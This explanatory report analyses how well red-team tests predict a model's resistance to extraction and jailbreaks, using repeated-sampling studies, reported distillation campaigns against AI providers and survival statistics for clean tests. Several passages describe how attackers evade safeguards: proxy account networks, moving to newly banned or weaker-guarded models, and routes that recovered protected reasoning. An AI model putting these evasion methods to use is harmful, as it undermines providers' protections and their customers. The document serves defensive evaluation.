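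Testers with access to the model's probabilities, such as its developer, can calculate what half a million attempts would achieve without making them. They run the passage through the model once, read off the probability of each correct token, and multiply these probabilities to get $p_z$. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the results matched. The calculation covers only repetitions of the same prompt with the same sampling settings, so it can't predict what an attacker would get from a better prompt.

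The main experiments used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data for the open Pythia models. Each prompt contained the first 50 tokens of an email, and the target was the next 50. With one greedy attempt, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the targets. With repeated random sampling, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share by roughly the same number of percentage points. The share could reach at most 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum was 16.07%.

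The maximum exists because the sampling method considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. An ending that contains a token outside the top 40 at its step can never appear, however many times the user asks.

A greedy test can also make extraction look easier than it is for a customer with few attempts. When a passage counted only if the user had a 99.9% chance of extracting it, it took about 169 attempts to match Pythia 2.8B's greedy rate. With a 50% chance, it took about 17. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could use rate limits to keep the number of attempts below what an attacker needs. They don't recommend a particular number of attempts or probability of extraction, because a 10% chance of leaking someone's phone number may be unacceptable while a 10% chance of repeating a stock phrase is harmless.

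With enough attempts, a model might also produce the right text by luck. To check this, the researchers tested Pythia 2.8B on emails that it had not seen in training. After 500,000 attempts, at $p = 0.9$, the share of exact matches was 0.3% for these emails and 4.4% for the Enron emails. So nearly all the Enron matches came from memorization.

The number of attempts also changed which of two models looked safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model also trained on the Enron emails. But GPT-Neo 1.3B leaked more passages at every number of attempts the researchers compared.

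*PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes the measure in a set of tools for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that don't write strictly from left to right. It would be harder to apply to protected reasoning, because a long reasoning trace is extremely unlikely to appear word for word even if its content leaks easily. Hayes and colleagues define a version that accepts near matches, but it can take a lot of computation. The attackers in their experiments also knew exactly how each email began, which many real attackers don't.

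### When targets differ

An attacker can extract some passages on the first try, but others would take millions of tries, so an average success rate can be a poor guide to how much more a longer attack would extract.

Suppose a tester finds that attempts to extract many pieces of hidden text succeed 10% of the time on average. Every piece might have the same 10% chance of being extracted per attempt, or the chances might vary. For example, they might follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.5 and 4.5. The mean is still 10%, but nearly a quarter of the pieces have a chance below 1% and about one in twelve has a chance above 30%. The table shows what share of the pieces would stay hidden after repeated attempts in each case.

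| Attempts on each target | Every target at 10% | Beta(0.5, 4.5), mean 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 2.1% |

A test with one attempt per target can't distinguish these cases. After 100 attempts, an attacker has almost everything in the first case but only four fifths in the second.

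In the second case, the easy targets fall early, so the ones left are harder. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds on a target that has held so far, falls from an average of 10% at the start to just under 0.5% after 100 failures. The attacker's progress slows but does not stop, and about two thirds of the targets that survive 100 attempts fall by the thousandth. A tester who saw successes become rare after 50 attempts and concluded that the remaining targets were safe would be wrong about most of them.

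Experiments with repeated attempts show much the same pattern. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks of several commercial models followed a power law in the number of attempts $k$:

$$-\log(\text{average success rate after } k \text{ attempts}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once the attack has succeeded on most targets, the left side is close to the share of targets where it has not. With $b = 0.5$, making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about 3.2, as in the lower rows of the table.

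This result was puzzling at first because, if attempts on one target are independent, the chance that it survives falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data on 159 harmful requests and found that each request did follow the exponential curve. The average fell more slowly because a few requests had a very small chance of success per attempt, and these made up most of the survivors after many attempts. They proved that a power law appears when the distribution of these chances has a particular shape close to zero. For a Beta distribution, the exponent $b$ is the first parameter.

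One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow this pattern. Every request succeeded on it within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard targets to slow the average decline, and the number of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the usual pattern when models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so it seems to come from repeated attempts at targets of varying difficulty rather than from anything specific to attacks.

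That is a reason to expect something similar in extraction, although these studies didn't test it. A developer could forecast a longer attack from a shorter one by estimating how the chance of success varies between targets and calculating the result from that, rather than by extending the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this method on artificial data with a known answer. It gave about a tenth of the usual error in the exponent, or the same error with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

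The forecast depends heavily on targets that nobody has broken. If a tester makes 100 attempts on each target and a fifth of the targets hold, the data can't show whether another attempt on one of those has a one in a thousand chance of success, one in a million or none. The fitted curve therefore relies on an assumption about those chances. The curve also describes one method repeated many times, so a different curve applies if an attacker finds a better method.

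### Longer conversations

More turns let an attacker respond to a refusal and build up context. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) gives exact figures for the Cisco tests that ranked models differently on single prompts than in conversations. Nearly all of these tests concerned jailbreaks and similar attacks rather than extraction.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
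|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models in conversations, but it was far more vulnerable to single prompts than GPT-5.4 or the Anthropic and Google models in the table.

The attack success rate for Nova 2 Lite fell in longer conversations because Cisco used different prompts and techniques in the two tests. The comparison measures the effect of those differences as well as the number of turns, so it doesn't show that longer conversations make the model safer. An attacker who can stop after the first message can't do worse by having the option to continue. Cisco also counted almost five attacks per conversation and reported the share of attacks that succeeded, so the chance of at least one success in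 a conversation could be much higher than the figures in the table.

Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, which Help Net Security also describes, found success rates two to ten times higher in conversations than with single prompts. These gains may come from only a few techniques. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of attempts to trick AI agents into making payments, separates the results by type of attack. At its second to fourth difficulty levels, attacks using a forged receipt succeeded once in 2,184 single-message tests and 112 times in 2,183 longer ones. The other five types together succeeded 9 times in 34,453 single-message tests and 18 times in 32,730 longer ones. Almost all the gain from longer conversations came from forged receipts, which the totals alone would not show.

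Cisco's data include one small category on extraction, labelled prompt extraction. Across all 15 models, 31 of 75 such attacks succeeded in conversations. With about five attacks per model, there are too few to rank the models. The result still suggests that conversations are worth including in a test of hidden text, especially as Cisco tested the models without the extra filters a commercial service would have.

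### Learning about the defence

Repeating the same attempt 1,000 times gives an attacker 1,000 chances at the same odds, but studying each failure may improve the odds of later attempts. The defender may be able to lower those odds again by using more compute on each answer.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied the effort of both the attacker and the model in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025). They tested jailbreaks, planted instructions and altered images, but not extraction. In one set of tests, the attacker inserted text into an arithmetic problem to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The researchers measured the attacker's effort by the length of the inserted text or the number of attempts, and the model's by how much computation it spent on reasoning before it answered. The attacks succeeded more often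 as the attacker's effort increased, but at any fixed level of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

By contrast, when the rules were less clear, as with requests whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the scoring program and the model's own policies rather than to a failure of the defence.

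Protected reasoning could fall on either side of this line. A model that prints its hidden text word for word has clearly failed. But a model is also supposed to explain its answers, and no sharp boundary separates a very thorough explanation from a paraphrase of the reasoning. Longer reasoning may therefore protect the exact text better than the content.

OpenAI also asked 40 human testers to attack the model at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which one they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest. After 100 attempts, the figures would be nearly 100% and 99%. Moving from the lowest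 level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful, but it would barely reduce a patient attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains from experience. The testers saved the prompts that worked at one level and tried them at the others. These prompts succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, about four times the rate of fresh attempts. An attacker who reuses successful prompts could therefore get much further with the same number of queries than one who starts again each time.

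A stronger attacker can matter more than a longer attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. If the scenarios had all been equally hard and each round of human testing had been independent of the others, the humans would have needed about 13 rounds to match GPT-Red. Some scenarios were surely harder than others, so they would probably have needed many more. These were mostly prompt injection tests, and GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a conversation, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed for some kinds of extraction.

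### Waiting for a new method

An attacker who sends no queries can still gain from waiting, because somebody else may find a flaw. OpenAI added protections in August 2026 to stop weaker models from writing out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning, but Xint, a company that looks for software vulnerabilities, found another route the same month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the August protections didn't cover the feature Xint used, and that Xint's attack worked at every level of reasoning it tried. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000.

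A developer who reran the August attacks in September could have recorded no successes while this second route was open. More attempts with the old attacks wouldn't have revealed it. For anyone who knew the new method, the success rate was high from the start and presumably fell to near zero on the day of the fix. A formula with one fixed value of $p$ can't describe such sudden changes in a defence.

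An attacker may also be able to store the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI sends and wait for a flaw that makes it readable. According to Tom's Hardware, one of OpenAI's repairs after the July campaign closed a route by which someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning could recover its contents. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since prevented older models with weaker safeguards from reading the protected reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so a flaw in an older model should no longer expose what the newer ones wrote.

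## How long and how large are real extraction campaigns?

Real attackers have run extraction campaigns for weeks or months, using thousands of accounts. Most of what outsiders know comes from figures that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about campaigns they say they found on their own services.

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described over 100,000 prompts that instructed Gemini to think in the same language as the question. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and it believes the attackers wanted the full text so they could copy the model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic blamed the Chinese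 developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese firms and gave totals for five of them. At the end of September, OpenAI disclosed a July campaign against its models, and The Tribune reports the main counts.

The table lists every campaign for which these companies gave a number of requests.

| Accused firm | Period | Requests | Accounts | What the attackers wanted | Reported outcome | Source |
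|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | Not given | Over 100,000 | Not given | Gemini's full reasoning | Google says it protected the reasoning | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Not given | Anthropic, February |
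| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, tool use | Not given | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions to train on | Xiaomi saved the exchanges | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Written-out reasoning, software engineering | Used to train Qwen models | Anthropic, September |
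| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Not given for the whole period | Reasoning | Recovered full reasoning | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Answers for customers, and training data | Moonshot saved at least some answers | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, cyber skills | Recorded reasoning | Anthropic, September |
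| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning | Recovered full reasoning | Anthropic, September |
| Partly Moonshot | 1–28 July | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 on those two days, over 15,000 in a wider cluster | Protected reasoning | Not given | The Tribune, on OpenAI |

Nobody has published a success rate for any of these campaigns. OpenAI described the 16,000 requests it reported as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware. For the successes in the table, Anthropic says that the firm obtained reasoning or trained on it, but doesn't say how much the firm's own model improved.

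The five totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. This doesn't show that extraction grew twelvefold, because the February figure has no dates and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns.

Many of the periods also cover only the days for which Anthropic gave a count, so the campaigns may have started earlier or continued later. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both of Anthropic's reports. If Anthropic is right about them, each was extracting from Claude before late February and still doing so in the summer. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI traced such activity back to late 2024 in their September advisory. The accused firms' efforts as a whole may therefore have lasted nearly two years.

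The campaigns also differed in how they spread their requests over time. Alibaba's requests averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months and peaked at nearly 3 million in a day. The operators in OpenAI's case sent few requests for three weeks and then 16,000 in two days, and OpenAI shut the campaign down three days later. A one-week test of account monitoring in early July would have covered only the quiet phase.

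### Comparing campaigns with test budgets

The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues used budgets of up to 10,000 queries. Anthropic's February total is 1,600 times that maximum, and Alibaba's is more than 15,000 times it. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have sent 10,000 requests in about five minutes.

The comparison shows that a competitor can send far more queries than researchers have used to test defences, and that a provider may not stop the attacker before the number gets very large. A defence that withstands 10,000 queries could still fail at a million, for instance if it works by making each answer slightly less useful.

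But this 1,600-fold difference in size doesn't show that the firms' copies were much better than the benchmark's. The February total combines exchanges from three firms, and DeepSeek's share of 150,000 is only 15 times the benchmark's largest budget. Each firm also had several aims. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, while each attacker in the benchmark trained a single surrogate, mostly on general questions.

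Attackers used many exchanges for purposes other than collecting new answers for a surrogate to imitate. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to Zhipu and says that most of them were for cleaning up reasoning Zhipu had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades as rewards in training another model. These uses help the attacker, but such an exchange isn't comparable to one question and answer in a benchmark.

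Exchange counts are also hard to interpret because a coding agent usually sends a new request after every step, such as opening a file or running a test. If an average task took 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks. Anthropic doesn't publish the average, so outsiders can't convert its totals into numbers of training examples.

Finally, the count of exchanges includes failed requests. An attacker who wants protected reasoning may instead get a refusal, a summary or an invented explanation. The number of useful answers could be close to the total number of exchanges for Alibaba and close to zero for the campaign that Google says it stopped.

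Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no numbers. If so, smaller tests can still help estimate what a copier gains, and the largest campaigns may have collected more than they needed. Anthropic could provide much better evidence by training a student model on different-sized samples of the exchanges it logged and publishing the student's scores.

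### How campaigns outlast account limits

Provider limits on how many requests each account can send would have had little effect on many of these campaigns. For four of the cases, dividing the total requests by the number of accounts and days gives a rough average of daily requests per account.

| Campaign | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | About 13 |
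| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Under 6 |
| The July burst at OpenAI | About 2 |

With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day. The limit would not have affected the average account in the other three cases, although some accounts were surely busier. It would also inconvenience legitimate customers, since a programmer using a coding agent can easily send more than 100 requests in a day.

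Attackers get so many accounts mainly from resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so firms there use proxy services that forward their requests to Claude. Anthropic says these services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from real customers. The provider's prices do little to deter someone who pays with a stolen card, although the proxy service may charge the attacker.

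Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. This makes it hard to judge an account by its traffic, much of which may be ordinary. The White House made a similar claim about tens of thousands of proxy accounts in an April memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from.

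Banning accounts interrupts a campaign but may not end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity. These measures probably hinder attackers more than per-account limits do, because attackers have to replace identities and infrastructure rather than just email addresses.

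An extraction campaign can also continue from one model to the next. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a provider waited until a month after release to test a model's resistance to extraction, such an attacker would have a month of access to an untested model.

Zhipu first targeted the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but Fable's safeguards made the attacks less effective and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model. Anthropic says they switched because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Zhipu was still able to extract similar skills from these models, so a good test result for a company's best-protected model is fairly weak evidence about what an attacker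 can get from its other models.

### Other people's conversations

An attacker can also collect a model's answers without sending it any queries. Anthropic says the Chinese firm SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people used Claude through apps and routing services, which recorded the conversations and sold them to data vendors.

Query tests don't cover the purchase of transcripts, because they measure what an attacker can get by sending prompts. A buyer of transcripts has no account to ban and never reaches a query limit. The prompts came from people who wanted help with their work, so a detector that looks for strange or repetitive prompts would find nothing. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so a firm that wants answers to 50,000 hard cybersecurity problems may not find them in other people's logs.

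Other firms appear to have set up ways to collect such conversations themselves. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the reseller's logs as training data. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm.

Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and Moonshot kept at least some of Claude's answers for training. Xiaomi also replayed its users' sessions through Claude but did not show them the results. Some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including names, company data and working passwords.

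Forwarded requests are natural, so the MMD detector would probably have trouble detecting Moonshot's traffic. In the October benchmark, it missed every batch of SeqKD's requests, which were mostly human-written. Anthropic says it identifies proxy networks from metadata and irregular account activity, a method that doesn't depend on how the prompts are worded.

A provider can make transcripts less valuable by changing what the answers contain. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, and says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. The same is true of transcripts that somebody buys, because they never contained the full reasoning. But OpenAI's experiment with two student models suggested that a copier can still learn a good deal from summaries.

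### Routes the testers did not expect

According to Tom's Hardware, researchers disclosed in August 2026 that they had recovered protected reasoning from three providers' models by a route the safeguards had not covered, which the providers then closed. More hours of testing on the expected route would not have revealed this weakness or the flaw that Xint found.

Copiers seem to have been using similar methods at about the same time. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI called the method in the July campaign novel and that outside researchers had reported a similar vulnerability. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered full reasoning by a related method. So the weakness the researchers found mattered outside the laboratory, and attackers may have exploited it before the providers knew of it.

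Attackers also appear to search deliberately for new extraction techniques. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent over 12,000 requests as an experiment, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack.

This was in effect the attacker's own extraction test, and it shows why a low average success rate can mislead. If one technique in a thousand had worked, the average would have been 0.1%, but the lab would have found 12 working techniques. Its success rate in the larger attack would have depended on those 12, not the average. Anthropic could have limited the damage by noticing the trial and blocking those techniques before the larger attack began.

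The trial also suggests that the number of distinct techniques is a better measure than total queries for comparing tests with real campaigns. A team that sends 12,000 requests using five techniques has tried far fewer ideas than this lab did with the same number of requests. Test reports should therefore give the number of distinct techniques and the parts of the service the testers attacked. Techniques can be hard to count, because two differently worded prompts may rely on the same trick, but even a rough count would help.

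### Disputes over who was responsible

OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson points out that the announcement cited no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it would share nothing more, for security reasons.

Moonshot had already denied in July that it used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware. That month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was not yet ready to accuse Moonshot of copying from OpenAI. The denial concerned one model and came two months before the September accusations, so it doesn't address them directly. A firm could also extract data from a rival without using it in a particular model. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied earlier American accusations of this kind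 and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

Anthropic described its evidence in more detail in February. It said it had matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the firm's public product plans. It also said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their services. This is a reasonable basis for an attribution, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records.

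Shared proxy networks make attribution errors more likely. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic may be right that all three firms used the network but still attribute some exchanges to the wrong firm. The totals for individual firms are therefore less certain than the claim that large-scale extraction took place.

The American government's September advisory supports much of the companies' account. MeriTalk lists the six firms in the advisory as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and all except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies may have their own evidence, but they may also have relied on what the companies told them, which would make the advisory weaker confirmation. The advisory's figures, billions of tokens and millions of interactions, are too vague to check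 Anthropic's numbers against.

The companies also have an interest in how readers understand the numbers. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. The figures may still be accurate, and only a provider can count requests on its own servers. But each company chose which campaigns to disclose and how to define extraction, and it could count only what it detected.

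The choice of cases may also misrepresent who the attackers are. Almost every firm named in these disclosures is Chinese, but Google Threat Intelligence Group says it saw extraction attempts from private companies and researchers all over the world, without naming them.

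## What does a test with no successful attack show?

The extraction campaigns that providers have reported lasted weeks or months, but most developers' tests are much shorter. If the testers never succeed, the developer must decide how much this clean test shows about an attacker who would have kept going. The testers define success in advance, for example as recovering one complete reasoning trace or, when the attacker copies a model's function, as training a surrogate that reaches a given score.

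Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know these patients survived to the end of the trial, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations censored. If 100 hours of testing produce no successful attack, the defence's time of failure is censored at 100 hours. The defence might have failed after more testing, or it might never have failed, and the test can't distinguish the two.

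A clean test can, however, rule out high hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance that a defence fails in the next hour of attack, given that it has held so far. A defence with a hazard rate of 10% per hour would almost never last 100 hours, so a clean test of that length is strong evidence that the rate is lower. But a defence with a hazard rate of 0.1% per hour would last 100 hours about 90% of the time, so the same test is hardly any evidence against that rate.

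### The rule of three

If $n$ independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit for $p$, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

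By the rule of three, a tester who makes 300 attempts without a success can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. The confidence refers to the method, because if the true rate were above 1%, at least 95% of tests of this length would find a success.

The same reasoning works for hours. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the chance of lasting $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 0.05 gives

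$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

In OpenAI's November test, 0.2% of attempts to recover earlier reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded. Another developer would need about 1,500 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that such attacks on its own model succeed less than 0.2% of the time.

### How far a clean test reaches

After 100 clean hours, the highest plausible hazard is about 3% per hour. A defence with that hazard might not last much longer. The lowest chance of surviving another $t$ hours that the test supports is $0.05^{\,t/100}$:

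| Further hours of attack | Lowest chance that the defence survives them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

So the developer can guarantee, at 95% confidence, only a 5% chance of surviving another 100 hours, and nothing useful about 1,000.

To support a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 hours, the test must be long enough that

$$0.05^{\,1000/T} = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 1000 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58{,}000$$

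That is about 28 years of full-time work for one tester, or 15 weeks for a team of 100. In general, a test has to run 58 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. The same multiple applies to attempts, so a developer would need about 930,000 attempts with no success to support a 95% chance that a campaign of 16,000 requests would fail.

These guarantees are worst cases, and the defence may be far stronger. A formula that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Laplace gives a less extreme estimate. Someone who at first considered every hazard rate equally plausible would, after $T$ clean hours, put the chance of surviving $t$ more at

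$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

After 100 clean hours, this gives a 50% chance of surviving another 100 and a 9% chance of surviving another 1,000. The estimate falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so it suits a defence that somebody will break eventually. Experience with jailbreaks supports that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a method that works across a range of forbidden requests) for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. A developer with good reason to think its defence might be unbreakable could give a higher estimate, but that reason would have to come from something other than the clean test.

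### When the hazard changes

All these figures assume that the hazard is the same during the test and afterwards. It may fall, because testers try their best ideas first and then run out. Hour 101 is then less dangerous than the average hour of the test, and the guarantees above are too pessimistic. The hazard may also rise, as attackers work out what a filter catches and build on attempts that nearly worked, which would make the guarantees too optimistic. A clean result alone doesn't show which case applies.

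The hazard can also jump when someone publishes an attack method. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw in the first, but over seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. The second system also had stronger safeguards, so the 40-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of publication alone. Still, an attacker can use a published method within minutes, however long it took to discover. If a developer tested for 1,000 hours without a successful attack before the method was published, that result therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk afterward.

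A hazard measured per day also changes whenever attackers work faster, as they did late in the July campaign against OpenAI. Measuring it per attempt or per hour of work avoids this problem.

### Ten testers for ten hours

With a constant hazard, it doesn't matter how testers divide the hours. One tester who works 100 hours has the same chance of success as ten testers combined who work ten hours each. If the hazard changes as each tester gains experience, the two tests can give very different results.

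A simple way to see this is to let one tester's chance of success within $t$ hours be

$$1 - e^{-(t/100)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when $k$ is 1, falls over time when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. In every case, one tester has a 63% chance of success within 100 hours.

| Each tester's hazard | One tester, 100 hours | Ten testers, 10 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Falls ($k = 0.5$) | 63% | 96% |
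| Constant ($k = 1$) | 63% | 63% |
| Rises ($k = 2$) | 63% | 10% |

If attackers succeed mostly by learning, a test with ten short-term testers would usually find no successful attack, even though one persistent attacker would probably get through. If they succeed mostly through ideas they have early on, ten fresh testers do better than one tired one. But that advantage depends on the ten having different ideas. If they all start with the same well-known tricks, they may achieve little more in ten hours than one of them would.

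A test report that gives only the total hours is incomplete, because readers also need to know how many people took part, how long each one worked, and whether they shared what they learned.

### Attempts that resemble one another

Repetition weakens the rule of three in the same way. Suppose a team sends 10,000 prompts, with 500 wordings of each of 20 techniques, and none succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.03%. But if the 500 wordings of a technique always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 20 independent attempts, and the limit is about 14%.

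Most cases fall between these extremes. A standard approximation for the number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of attempts, $m$ is the number per technique, and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts that use the same technique. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 prompts to about 196, and raises the limit from 0.03% to 1.5%.

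Testers normally estimate $\rho$ by checking whether successes cluster on certain techniques. When no attack has succeeded, they have to guess $\rho$ or use a value from an earlier test. It is therefore safer to use the number of distinct techniques in the rule of three than the number of prompts, as long as each technique was tried adequately.

### Forecasting from attempts that failed

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike, but some come much closer to success than others. Because a model picks its words partly at random, a prompt that produced a refusal in the test might produce a forbidden answer once in every thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use differences in this probability between prompts to forecast what a much larger set of prompts, including new ones, would achieve. The repeated-sampling studies described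 earlier instead forecast the effect of more attempts on the same targets.

The researchers start by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They do this either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of one particular answer from the model. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. It is roughly what the strongest of $n$ prompts will achieve. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm approximately follows a power law:

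$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten strongest prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers. In these invented figures, $c$ is about 0.3, so $-\log Q(n)$ halves with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Prompts | Strongest prompt's chance of working |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
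| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A test that sent each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no successful attack. But the developer could use the elicitation probabilities to predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that works a tenth of the time.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the strongest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one set of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is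 the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the strongest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a developer can calculate it with little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted any that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

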